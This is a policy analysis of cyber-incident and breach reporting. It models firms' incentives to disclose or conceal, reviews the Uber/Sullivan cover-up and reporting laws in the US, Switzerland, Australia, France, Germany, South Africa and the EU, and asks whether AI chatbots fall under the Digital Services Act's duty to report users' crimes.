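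The regulator therefore audits firms at random and penalises any that have an unreported breach. Call the cost of disclosure D, the sanction S and the chance of an audit a. A firm that reports pays D. A firm that conceals a breach pays nothing if no audit comes, and D + S if one does, which averages a(D + S). Reporting is the cheaper choice once the chance of an audit reaches:

a = D ÷ (D + S)

If the sanction equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would need about 40,000 audits in each period. If the sanction were nine times the cost of disclosure, auditing one firm in ten, or 8,000 firms, would be enough.

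An audit can't easily distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so in the model both pay the same sanction if the auditor finds signs of an unreported breach. Suppose disclosure costs €1 million. A breached firm that noticed nothing might face a 50% chance of a €2 million sanction or a 10% chance of a €10 million one. The average penalty is €1 million in both cases, equal to the cost of disclosure, but the larger sanction could ruin a firm that had concealed nothing.

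If the law excused firms that didn't know about a breach, firms that had concealed one would claim ignorance too, and some firms would stop looking for breaches. Punishing ignorance at least gives firms a reason to improve their detection. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a firm becomes aware of a breach, which is fairer to honest victims but encourages disputes over when the firm knew.

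Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting with audits reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure is cheap, firms detect most breaches and the regulator makes good use of what it learns. They found no empirical evidence on how well regulators use this information. Their model assumes that audits find every breach, which favors the law, but it leaves out the benefit to customers, who can protect themselves once they know. An investigator with access to emails and payment records will also sometimes find proof of concealment that a technical audit would miss.

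### When silence costs less than reporting

The audit model is a special case of a more general rule. Let C be the cost of reporting, q the chance that silence is discovered, F the penalty and L the added loss from exposed concealment, including lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that reports pays C. A firm that stays silent pays F + L if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, so silence costs q(F + L) on average. A firm that follows cost alone reports when:

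C < q(F + L)

Suppose reporting a breach costs a company $2 million, while being caught hiding it costs $6 million: a $1 million penalty and $5 million from the exposure. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above one third. If managers put that chance at 20%, silence costs an average of $1.2 million, so they keep quiet. At 50% it costs $3 million, so they report.

Changing each amount shows where a legislator has the most leverage:

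| Change to the example | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Double the penalty to $2 million | 29% |
| Double the loss from exposure to $10 million | 18% |
| Halve the cost of reporting to $1 million | 17% |

A legislator who changed only the penalty would have to raise it from $1 million to $7 million to match the effect of halving the cost of reporting. Small penalties may be one reason Bisogni and colleagues found no clear effect from capping fines or letting customers sue. Their estimates are imprecise, though. The plausible effect of a right to sue ranged from 6% fewer known breaches to 35% more.

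The rule also helps explain why companies might hide their worst attacks. Reporting a more serious breach brings more lawsuits and worries more customers, so companies have more reason to stay silent as the damage grows, unless discovery also becomes more likely or its consequences worse. The rule is also consistent with the finding that companies with more analysts disclose more readily, because analysts make discovery more likely.

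Managers consider more than cost. Many will report because the law requires it, and few can put a number on q. The rule also doesn't cover breaches the firm hasn't noticed, and it treats the firm as a single decision-maker, though the person who decides may have more to lose from a report than the shareholders do.

### Uber's concealed breach

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over a 2014 breach. A hacker had found a login key in code publicly visible online and used it to download data about tens of thousands of drivers. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in his criminal case, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), describes what followed.

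In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber again with the same kind of key. They took the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people and, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, the personal details of 57 million customers. Sullivan had recently testified to the FTC about Uber's encryption, and he and his team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly".

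Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They presented the payment as a bug bounty, a reward companies offer researchers for finding security flaws. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted.

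The breach stayed secret for about a year. In the autumn of 2017 Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with additional reporting obligations.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a known felony instead of reporting it to the authorities. Neither crime violates a notification law. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that Uber could not authorise a hack after it had happened. It upheld both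 convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November.

Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, and the justices were due to consider the petition on 25 June (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). In his petition (2026), he asked whether a jury must find a link, or "nexus", between a defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding before convicting the defendant of obstruction. His question did not concern the misprision charge.

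Under the cost rule, C was unusually high for Uber in 2016 because a report would have contradicted what the company was telling its regulator. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to try to reduce q. The payment kept them quiet, at least for a while, but a secret that a whole team shares can also come out when the management changes.

The prosecution mainly raised F. Security chiefs could once assume that the company would bear any penalty for silence, while a report might end their own careers. Now they also have to consider that silence could give them a criminal record. If the threat of prosecution added the equivalent of $3 million to F in the example above, reporting would cost less than silence once the chance of discovery exceeded 22%, instead of 33%.

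That increase applies mainly to active cover-ups. Sullivan misled a regulator during an open investigation and disguised a payment to criminals. An executive who decides that a breach is too minor to notify, when there is no investigation and the hackers have not been paid, runs a much smaller risk of prosecution. The conviction therefore gives executives a strong reason not to lie about a breach but a weaker reason to report it.

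## Deadlines for attacked organisations in four countries

Breach notification laws cover stolen personal data, but some of the worst attacks involve none. For example, criminals can stop a water company's pumps without touching its customers' records. Since 2022, the United States, Switzerland, Australia and France have each passed a law covering the attack itself or the ransom that follows, with a reporting deadline set in hours.

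| | United States | Switzerland | Australia | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred; payment of a ransom | Discovery of a serious attack on critical infrastructure | Payment of a ransom | Knowledge of an attack, if the victim wants its insurer to pay |
| Deadline | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransoms | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
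| Recipient | National cyber agency | National cyber agency | Federal government, through its cyber agency | Police or prosecutors |
| Cost of silence | No set fine; subpoena, then court; contractors may lose federal work | Fine of up to CHF 100,000 | Civil penalty | Loss of the insurance payout |
| Protection for the reporter | Regulators and courts may not use the report against it | No need to incriminate oneself | Limits on use against the reporter | None in the insurance rule |
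| Results | Rule still pending on 10 November 2026 | 200 reports in the first half of 2026; compliance unknown | Compliance unknown | Effect unknown |

Under the French law, a victim has to go to the police or prosecutors only if it wants to keep its insurance claim, so the law isn't strictly a reporting duty. None of the other three laws requires victims to go to the police or prosecutors.

### Who would have to report in the United States

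Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has historically relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces the law to worries that this reliance left the government unaware of major attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the software company's customers' networks by hiding malicious code in its updates. A ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led the company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure.

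The statute in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives an organisation 72 hours to report a covered incident, starting when it "reasonably believes" that the incident has happened. CISA may not require a report sooner. Reasonable belief takes more than suspicion but less than certainty, so a company and CISA could easily disagree about when the 72 hours began. After reporting, the organisation must send updates if it learns something substantial, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

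Ransom payments have their own reporting deadline of 24 hours after payment, even when the attack was too small to count as a covered incident. An insurer, law firm or security company may file the incident report or the ransom report for the victim, but the victim remains responsible for it. Anyone who knowingly pays a ransom on a victim's behalf must also tell the victim about the duty to report. This could be important because many firms leave the response to an attack to outside consultants.

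Congress let CISA decide which organisations the law covers. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), CISA proposed in 2024 to cover any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business. The rule would also cover some organisations of any size, such as hospitals, communications providers and certain defence contractors. In total, it would cover about 316,000 organisations, of which 72,000 are defence contractors and subcontractors.

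CISA expected these organisations to file more than 200,000 reports by 2033, at a total cost of $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. That is roughly two reports for every three organisations over several years, which means many would never file one. The total works out to about $13,000 per report, but it also includes the time organisations spend learning the rule, record storage and the government's own expenses, so filling in the form would cost much less.

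Under the proposal, an incident would have to be reported if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affected safety, significantly disrupted operations, or came through a significant compromise of a third party such as a supplier. The affected system need not be critical itself, so a power company would have to report an attack that wrecked its payroll system even if its electricity supply continued. The statute excludes security tests that the owner asked for and threats of disruption that an extortionist has not carried out.

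### What the government may do with a report

CIRCIA contains a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from liability for making a report. Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital's records system because its staff never fixed a known flaw, and the hospital reports the attack to CISA. Under the provisions on govinfo, a regulator may not punish the hospital using information it obtained solely through that report. Nobody can use the report as evidence in court, nor any drafts and emails that the hospital wrote solely to prepare it. Nobody can obtain the report through a public records request either. If somebody sues the hospital just for submitting the report, the court must dismiss the case.

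This protection does not cover the hospital's other records. A patient who sues over the attack can still ask for the server logs and the email in which someone decided to postpone the repair. A regulator that learns of the attack from a newspaper can still investigate. The safe harbour therefore removes the risk that reporting adds, but leaves the hospital as exposed as if it had not reported the attack and the news had come out anyway.

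That may be enough to keep the harm to a reporting company fairly small. For the listed companies that Amir and colleagues studied, much of the harm from disclosure came from investors and lawsuits, which both follow from publicity. A report to CISA is confidential, and the agency has to conceal the victim's identity when it warns other companies, though a cautious lawyer might still worry about leaks.

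As an exception, a regulator may use the information if it expressly lets firms meet its own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Companies have asked for such arrangements to avoid filing twice, but under this clause they could lose some of their protection as a result.

Reports can also reach the police. CISA has to make each one available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and they may use it to investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident. A company that would not have contacted the FBI itself might therefore inform it through CISA.

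### What silence would cost an American company

The statute sets no fine for missing the deadline. Under the enforcement provisions on govinfo, CISA may ask an organisation for information if it has reason to believe the organisation has hidden an incident. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand the information over. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General may bring a civil suit, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Federal contractors also risk suspension or debarment, which would stop them winning government work.

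The law treats a company's answer to CISA's first request like an ordinary report, with the same protections. But if the company waits for a subpoena, CISA may pass the facts to prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against the company.

This gives companies a strong reason to answer the first letter and a much weaker one to report before it arrives. A company that cared only about cost could keep quiet, wait to see whether CISA noticed, and then cooperate fully. In the cost rule, the penalty F is close to zero for such a company, which leaves mainly the loss from exposure. Congress seems to have cared more about getting the information than about punishing those who withheld it. CISA must even consider how hard it was to tell whether the incident qualified. State and local governments are exempt from the whole sequence.

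Once the rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA should therefore easily find companies that report only to another agency, such as a defence contractor that tells the Department of Defense but forgets CISA. A company that tells nobody is much harder to detect, and the law does not provide for random audits of the kind that Laube and Böhme modelled.

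CISA will have to publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year. Those figures will show how often it suspected an organisation of not reporting an incident, but they will not give a compliance rate. A small number could mean either that nearly every organisation reports or that CISA rarely finds out about those that don't.

### Objections to the American rule, and its delays

Companies and trade groups submitted hundreds of comments on the proposal, and CISA heard more objections at public meetings in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarises these objections. Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test, which would cover a large company merely for belonging to one of the 16 sectors. Several predicted over-reporting, with companies filing so many weak reports that CISA would struggle to find the important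 ones. CISA repeatedly asked speakers for alternative wording and objective criteria, but did not promise to change either definition.

The forecast volume seems manageable. If reporting had started in 2026, 200,000 reports by 2033 would average about 25,000 a year. Switzerland's cyber agency, in a far smaller country, receives more than that in six months, though most of those reports come from members of the public and are presumably much simpler. The quality of reports is a more serious worry. Firms can be subpoenaed if they don't report and are broadly protected for anything they file, so they have good reason to report doubtful cases, as Dutch firms may have done under the European data protection rules.

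The objection that CIRCIA duplicates existing reporting duties is stronger. Defence contractors already report incidents to the Department of Defense, listed companies report material ones to investors, and hospitals have duties under health privacy law. CIRCIA excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But the exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement to share reports, and the 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling,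 expected any harmonisation to be limited.

Speakers also complained that 72 hours was too short for the detail CISA wanted, and that a central store of companies' unrepaired weaknesses would attract hackers. CISA replied to the first complaint that a company can file what it knows and add the rest later. It seemed willing to ask for less information in response to the second. Yet on 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form for the reports it already receives, with questions about the attackers' techniques. CISA did not indicate whether it would use the same form under the new rule (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

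The reporting duty is not yet in force. Congress told CISA to propose a rule by 15 March 2024 and to finish it within 18 months of the proposal. CISA published the proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on 4 April, which made the final rule due in October 2025. By August 2025 the government was planning for May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed the public meetings, and the target moved to September 2026.

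CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. A few days later, when the text was not yet public, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) encouraged companies to lobby for changes. On 10 November, more than four and a half years after the law passed, Mascellino found the rule still listed as pending. Such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. Organisations won't necessarily have to report as soon as the rule is published, because the rule has to set the dates on which reporting must begin.

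As of that November update, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. There is therefore no record of compliance with CIRCIA, and one can't be inferred from the number of reports CISA now receives from private companies.

### Switzerland's 24 hours

Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in Switzerland have had to report certain attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, or BACS in German) within 24 hours of discovering them. These operators include energy and water suppliers, transport companies and local administrations, according to datensicherheit.de's *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions*. The Information Security Act covers, among others, attacks that threaten the operator's ability to function, leak or alter information, or involve extortion. An operator can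 send any details missing from the first report later, and the person who files the report need not give information that would incriminate them.

The reporting duty carried no penalty for its first six months. Since October 2025, violations have carried fines of up to CHF 100,000, according to MilesGuard's *ISG Reporting Obligation* (2026). The act allows the fine only when someone deliberately disobeys a formal order from the NCSC. An operator that stays silent and then complies when the NCSC finds out should avoid the fine, so the incentive resembles the American one.

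The NCSC received 164 reports in the first six months, from April to September 2025, and was satisfied at that point that operators were reporting on time, according to save.ch's *Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure*. It counted 145 reports for July to December 2025, in BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026), and 200 for January to June 2026, in NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026). The first two periods overlap by three months, so adding the three figures would count some reports twice. The total for the first 15 months is between 364 and 509.

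Three overlapping figures are not enough to show whether the fines caused the rise from 145 to 200 reports. Operators filed 164 reports in the six months before any fines existed, and only 145 in a six-month period when fines applied for three months. The number of attacks may have changed, more operators may have learned about the duty, or a single campaign against many of them may have added dozens of reports.

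A fairly wide range of operators filed mandatory reports in the second half of 2025, with 25% coming from the public sector, 18% from IT and telecommunications, and 15.7% from finance and insurance. The most common attacks were hacking, stolen login details and attempts to knock websites offline. Only about 7% of the reports, or roughly ten, involved ransomware. BACS heard directly about 57 ransomware incidents in those six months through mandatory and voluntary reports combined, so mandatory reports accounted for about a sixth of them. A government that wanted to know about ransomware across the whole economy would still depend mostly on voluntary reports.

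The duty doesn't seem to have discouraged voluntary reporting. The NCSC received 27,128 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 29,006 in the previous half-year, and describes the level as stable. About nine in ten of the voluntary reports in 2025 came from the public rather than from companies, associations or authorities, so the total is a poor guide to voluntary reporting by businesses.

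The NCSC's satisfaction with its operators applies only to those it heard from. A report within 24 hours shows that its sender complied, but other operators may not have reported their attacks. The counts come without an independent estimate of how many attacks met the reporting trigger, so the compliance rate is unknown.

### Australia's duty to report ransoms

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has a narrower trigger, requiring a business to report only if it pays a ransom or another extortion demand after a cyberattack, or learns that someone has paid on its behalf. The business then has 72 hours to tell the federal government through the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. The duty began on 30 May 2025. As passed, the act covers businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million and those responsible for certain critical infrastructure.

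A payment is a much clearer event than a "substantial" incident or a breach likely to cause harm. A company that has just transferred cryptocurrency to a criminal can't plausibly plead a lack of evidence, as some Australian victims did under the privacy law. But the government hears nothing under this duty from victims that refuse to pay, who may have suffered just as badly.

The act sets a base civil penalty of 60 penalty units, which was worth A$19,800 when the duty began, and the government planned to focus on education rather than enforcement until the end of 2025. Even if a court imposed five times that amount, and a company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for not reporting would be less than A$50,000. That is a small deterrent to a company that has paid a ransom of A$1 million and badly wants to keep it quiet.

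The law therefore depends on limiting the legal risk of reporting. Officials may use the information to help the victim and respond to the attack, but generally not to pursue the business for other regulatory breaches. This protection does not cover criminal offences. The limits resemble the American ones, which also let investigators use the underlying facts if they find them some other way.

Compliance is unknown here as well. Measuring it would require comparing the number of reported ransoms with an estimate of how many ransoms covered businesses paid in all. That is hard to estimate because both the payer and the gang usually want to keep the payment secret. Cryptocurrency records might eventually provide an estimate, since investigators can sometimes trace payments to a gang's accounts, but they would still have to work out which payments came from Australian businesses above the turnover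 threshold.

### France's condition on insurance

A French law of January 2023 enforces its reporting deadline through insurance instead of fines. Since April 2023, an insurer may compensate a business for losses from a hack only if the business has filed a criminal complaint within 72 hours of learning about the attack. The condition applies to companies and other organisations, and to individuals only in their professional activity.

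This changes the victim's calculation in a way that a fine can't. A fine costs a silent company something only if somebody discovers the silence, but a company that files no complaint loses its payout for certain. If I is the payout, the cost rule becomes:

C < I + q(F + L)

The company in the earlier example, with the amounts now in euros, kept quiet because reporting would cost €2 million, while silence cost €1.2 million on average. If silence also meant losing a €1 million insurance payout, it would cost €2.2 million, and the company would do better to file the complaint, without the state having to find any hidden attacks.

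The condition puts no pressure on a company that has nothing to claim, either because it is uninsured or because its loss is smaller than its deductible. That probably excludes most incidents, since a typical one costs the victim almost nothing. A company that values secrecy more than the payout can also cover the damage itself. The condition should work best on expensive attacks against insured companies, which the police also have most reason to hear about.

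A small firm that spends four days restoring its computers before reading its policy could lose its cover, even if it never meant to hide anything. Insurers and their customers may also argue over exactly when the customer learned of the attack. The insurer has some reason to dispute the time, since it saves money when a complaint is late.

It is unclear whether the law has led French companies to file more complaints. A rise in complaints since April 2023 would not be enough to show this, because the number of attacks changes too. A better test would compare insured with uninsured companies before and after that date. Insurance made no clear difference to reporting in the British data, so if insured French companies reported far more often than uninsured ones, the law would be a plausible reason.

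### Which parts of these laws have evidence behind them

Swiss operators have managed to report within 24 hours, at least in the cases the NCSC knows about, and they could send missing details later. American companies could do the same under CISA's proposal, so the objection to the 72-hour deadline looks weak as long as the first form is short.

There is less evidence for fines. Neither the Swiss counts nor Bisogni and colleagues' comparison of American state laws showed an effect. Their more robust result, on notifying credit reporting agencies, gives some reason to think that sending reports to more bodies uncovers more breaches. CIRCIA's requirement that federal agencies share reports may have a similar effect, although reports to CISA will stay confidential, while state breach notices often became public.

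Part of the case for a clear reporting trigger rests on evidence that vaguer duties let Australian victims avoid notification and gave American managers time to trade on what they knew. Neither finding comes from a law on ransom payments.

The case for limiting the use of a report against the reporter, and for the French condition on insurance, rests on reasoning. That reasoning is good, particularly for insurance, where an organisation that doesn't report loses its payout whether or not it is caught. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which halving the cost of reporting had a much larger effect than doubling the penalty. But a safe harbour won't influence a manager who hasn't heard of it or doesn't trust it.

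Switzerland could probably produce the first real compliance figure. The NCSC recorded 79 Swiss ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, including both cases that victims reported and cases it observed itself. If it checked which of the observed victims were operators with a duty to report, and how many of those had reported, it would have a rough compliance rate for at least one kind of attack. The lists of victims that some gangs publish would make the check easier, though victims who pay quickly often never appear on them.

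## Laws that make online services report users' crimes to the police

An AI developer that finds a user planning a murder is more like a social network whose member is threatening someone than like a hacked company. Three laws show how governments have tried to make online services report their users.

| | South Africa | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 54 of the Cybercrimes Act | 2021 amendment to the Network Enforcement Act | Article 18 of the Digital Services Act |
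| Who must report | Communications providers and financial institutions | Large social networks | Hosting services |
| Crimes covered | Certain cybercrimes involving the provider's service or network | Listed offences, including hate speech | Crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |
| Trigger | Awareness of the offence | A complaint about a post that the network then removes, plus signs of a listed offence | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion |
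| Status | Not in force at the end of 2025 | Largely replaced by Article 18 | In force for all hosting services since February 2024 |

### South Africa's unused section

Section 54 of the *Cybercrimes Act, 2020 (Act No. 19 of 2020)* (acts.co.za, 2020) gives a provider 72 hours, where feasible, to report an offence to the South African Police Service. The 72 hours start when the provider "is aware or becomes aware" that its service or network is involved. The provider must also preserve any information that could help investigators.

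The wording covers both crimes against a company and crimes its customers commit using its services. A bank might have to report a hacker who broke into its network, but also an account holder who used its app to defraud someone.

Much of the act took effect on 1 December 2021, but the commencement list in the South African Government's *Cybercrimes Act 19 of 2020* (2021) does not include section 54. In its July 2024 article *Entities will be required to report cybercrime within 72 hours*, Engineering News expected the section to take effect soon. The section was still not in force when the law firm Baker McKenzie last reviewed its handbook, *Security Requirements and Breach Notification* (2025), on 31 December 2025.

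It is unclear why the government held the section back. One possible reason is that the section can't work until the classes of offence it covers are determined under a separate subsection and providers have an official form for their reports. But that explains a delay of a few months better than one of four years.

Because the section isn't in force, South Africa has no record of whether banks and service providers comply with it. If it takes effect as written, providers that rarely check how customers use their services will have little to report.

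### Germany's duty on social networks

From 1 February 2022, large social networks in Germany had to send certain posts and data about the users who posted them to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). According to *YouTube vs. das NetzDG* (Holznagel, 2021), this duty applied only if a user had complained about the post, the network had removed it, and there were signs of a listed offence.

User complaints triggered this duty, so a network couldn't easily avoid it by not monitoring what users posted. The same trigger would be almost useless for chatbots, because there is rarely anyone else in the conversation to complain.

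The government expected about 250,000 reports a year, leading to about 150,000 investigations, according to a Bundestag paper. A prosecutor can handle 800 to 850 such cases a year, so the investigations alone would have occupied about 180 prosecutors. The forecast implied that the police would also receive about 100,000 reports a year that led to no investigation. User data could reach the police before it was clear that anyone had committed a crime, as Reuters' *German court rules against online hate-speech law* (2022) explains, and critics objected to this. The eco Association (2022), which represents internet companies, argued that law enforcement was the state's job, not the companies'.

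Google challenged the duty in the Cologne administrative court in July 2021, before the duty took effect. Meta, Twitter and TikTok also sued. The justice ministry promised not to act against the companies that sued for failing to report until the court had ruled on their urgent applications. The government confirmed this to parliament in *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022).

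On 1 March 2022 the court ruled that Google and Meta did not have to comply for the time being because the duty breached EU law, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Under EU law, the country where an online service is established normally regulates it, and another country must follow a consultation procedure to make an exception. Germany had not done so, and the court found no urgency that would have excused this. Because the court decided the case on these procedural grounds, it did not settle whether a government may make platforms report their users.

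The government had already promised not to act against the companies that sued, and the ministry did not appeal. The office responsible for enforcement said it would respect the court's view in other cases too. By May 2022 none of the networks covered by the duty had connected to the BKA's reporting system. Any that had not sued may have broken the law for a few weeks, but this is mainly a case of the government choosing not to enforce the duty.

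The BKA had already opened an office to process the reports. It received 36,015 between January 2024 and June 2025, or about 24,000 a year, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025). Nearly all came from hotlines and public bodies. The Bundesregierung's *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen im Umfeld der Zentralen Meldestelle* (2025) groups platforms' reports with posts the BKA found itself, in an "other" category. That category contained only 1,215 reports, about 3% of the total.

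### The wording of Article 18

By then the Digital Services Act had largely replaced the German law. The Act's reporting duty applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. According to *Article 18 Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*, a service must report when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". The duty covers suspected crimes that have happened, are under way or are "likely to take place".

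The service must then promptly report its suspicion, and all the relevant information it has, to the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based, Europol, or both.

This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent threat. A plan to poison a relative next month would meet the lower threshold if it seemed likely to go ahead. Imminence matters more for how the police prioritise reports than for whether providers must make them. On the Bundeskriminalamt reporting portal, providers mark a report as a threat case if harm is reasonably probable in the foreseeable future.

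The range of crimes is much less clear. The act's preamble mentions human trafficking, terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, but only as examples. In its first annual report on the duty, the Bundesregierung (2025) called the article very vague. In its submission on Article 18 (2026), the software industry group BSA asked for clearer guidance on which offences count, what triggers the duty and which authority to tell. It also pointed out that companies often have little context for what they see.

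### Why the largest platforms report so little

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act has covered the largest platforms since August 2023 and other hosting services since February 2024. By the end of 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had received 1,789 reports that providers sent it directly and that it could identify as Article 18 reports. Only 95 of them, 13 in 2023 and 82 in 2024, came from very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU lists 25 such services, so they sent an average of about three reports each in 2024.

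Three smaller providers sent 87% of the reports: the chat service Knuddels (752), the web host Hetzner (403) and Deutscher Chat (396). The German government thinks the largest platforms may be failing to carry out their duty. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, has been more critical. According to heise online, he said the major services had reported just 61 cases in a year when the BKA had sent them 11,000 links to content.

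Different reporting routes probably explain part of the gap between Knuddels and the largest platforms. At least 1,000 of the 1,789 direct reports concerned sexual offences, nearly all of them against children or teenagers. Companies that operate in the United States must report child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, which passed on 127,359 reports from the very large services to the BKA in 2024. The German government also counts those as Article 18 reports, but does not include them in the 1,789. If an adult sends abuse images to a child on Knuddels, the report is therefore added to the direct count, whereas a report of a similar case on Instagram would probably reach Germany through NCMEC.

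Direct reports may also be missing from the count. The BKA is Germany's central recipient, but providers can write to any German police force or prosecutor instead, and the BKA may not recognise an unlabelled report.

Münch's comparison has another weakness, because most illegal posts do not threaten anyone's life. The BKA's office for illegal posts forwarded 20,425 cases to German authorities between January 2024 and June 2025. Only 26 were classed as threats against a person and 45 as threats of serious crimes that disturb the public peace, together about 0.3%. The hotlines that found most of these posts looked for public hate speech, so they would have missed threats in private groups. Even so, the figures show why the old forecast of 250,000 reports a year is a poor guide to the number of reports under Article 18, which covers a much narrower set of crimes.

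Eighty-two direct reports in a year still seem very few for the largest online services in a country of more than 80 million people. Some of these companies are probably not reporting cases they should, but the German figures can't show how many, because only the companies know how often they became aware of a suspected crime.

The BKA considered 71% of the reports from 2024 relevant to the police, including a few suicide threats, which involve danger but no crime. Over-reporting was therefore mild. The larger problem was that usable reports lacked basic information. The BKA could identify the responsible local authority in only 64% of cases, largely because providers left out details or sent them in an unsuitable format. A clear reporting form could fix this more easily than a higher reporting threshold.

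### Little pressure to comply

The BKA can't fine a platform for failing to report, and Münch has called for tougher rules that include fines. Germany's regulator for the act can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in serious cases. It had opened 30 proceedings by the end of 2025 but issued no fines or orders that year, according to the Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026).

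That regulator supervises only companies with a base or legal representative in Germany, and many of the largest platforms have theirs in Ireland. In 2025 it forwarded 255 complaints to its counterparts in other EU countries, 237 of them to Ireland.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case concerned a misleading verification system, a poor advertising database and researchers' access to data, not reports to the police.

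At that time, the Commission was still working out what Article 18 covers. From November 2025 to January 2026, it asked companies and other interested parties which offences fall under the article and how a service can identify the right country to notify (*Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions*, 2026). A regulator would struggle to justify a large fine for breaking a rule whose scope is still under discussion. For now, there is much better evidence that enforcement is weak than that violations are widespread.

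### When a company chooses not to look

Even if strictly enforced, the reporting duty in Article 18 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) would not apply to a company that has avoided learning about its users' crimes. The Act rules out any general obligation on services to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity, so a service can read less, and therefore have less to report, without breaching that duty.

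Judging services by the share of known cases they report can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two services each have 100 users who are planning violence. The first searches for threats, finds 80 of these users and reports 60. The second doesn't search, learns of four users through complaints and reports all four. The first has reported 75% of the cases it knew about and the second 100%, but the first has reported 15 times as many users to the police. A fine for each known case left unreported would fall only on the first service, which could avoid future fines by searching less.

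It is also unclear whether a company counts as aware of something that only its software has flagged. If an automated flag is enough, a service with millions of false alarms could have more decisions to make than it can handle. If a person must read the message, a service could limit its duty to report by employing fewer reviewers, and so could an AI developer that relies on human reviewers.

### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

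Article 18 of the Digital Services Act binds an AI developer only if its chatbot counts as a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot that keeps old conversations and uploaded files for the user to return to seems to fit. But a chatbot's main purpose is to generate answers, which come from the developer's model rather than from a user. A developer could argue that it stores messages only as part of that service.

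The case for calling an AI chatbot a hosting service seems stronger for reports to the police, because the evidence of a planned crime is usually in what the user typed or uploaded. The case would be weaker for a user who had switched off chat history and so had hardly asked the developer to store anything.

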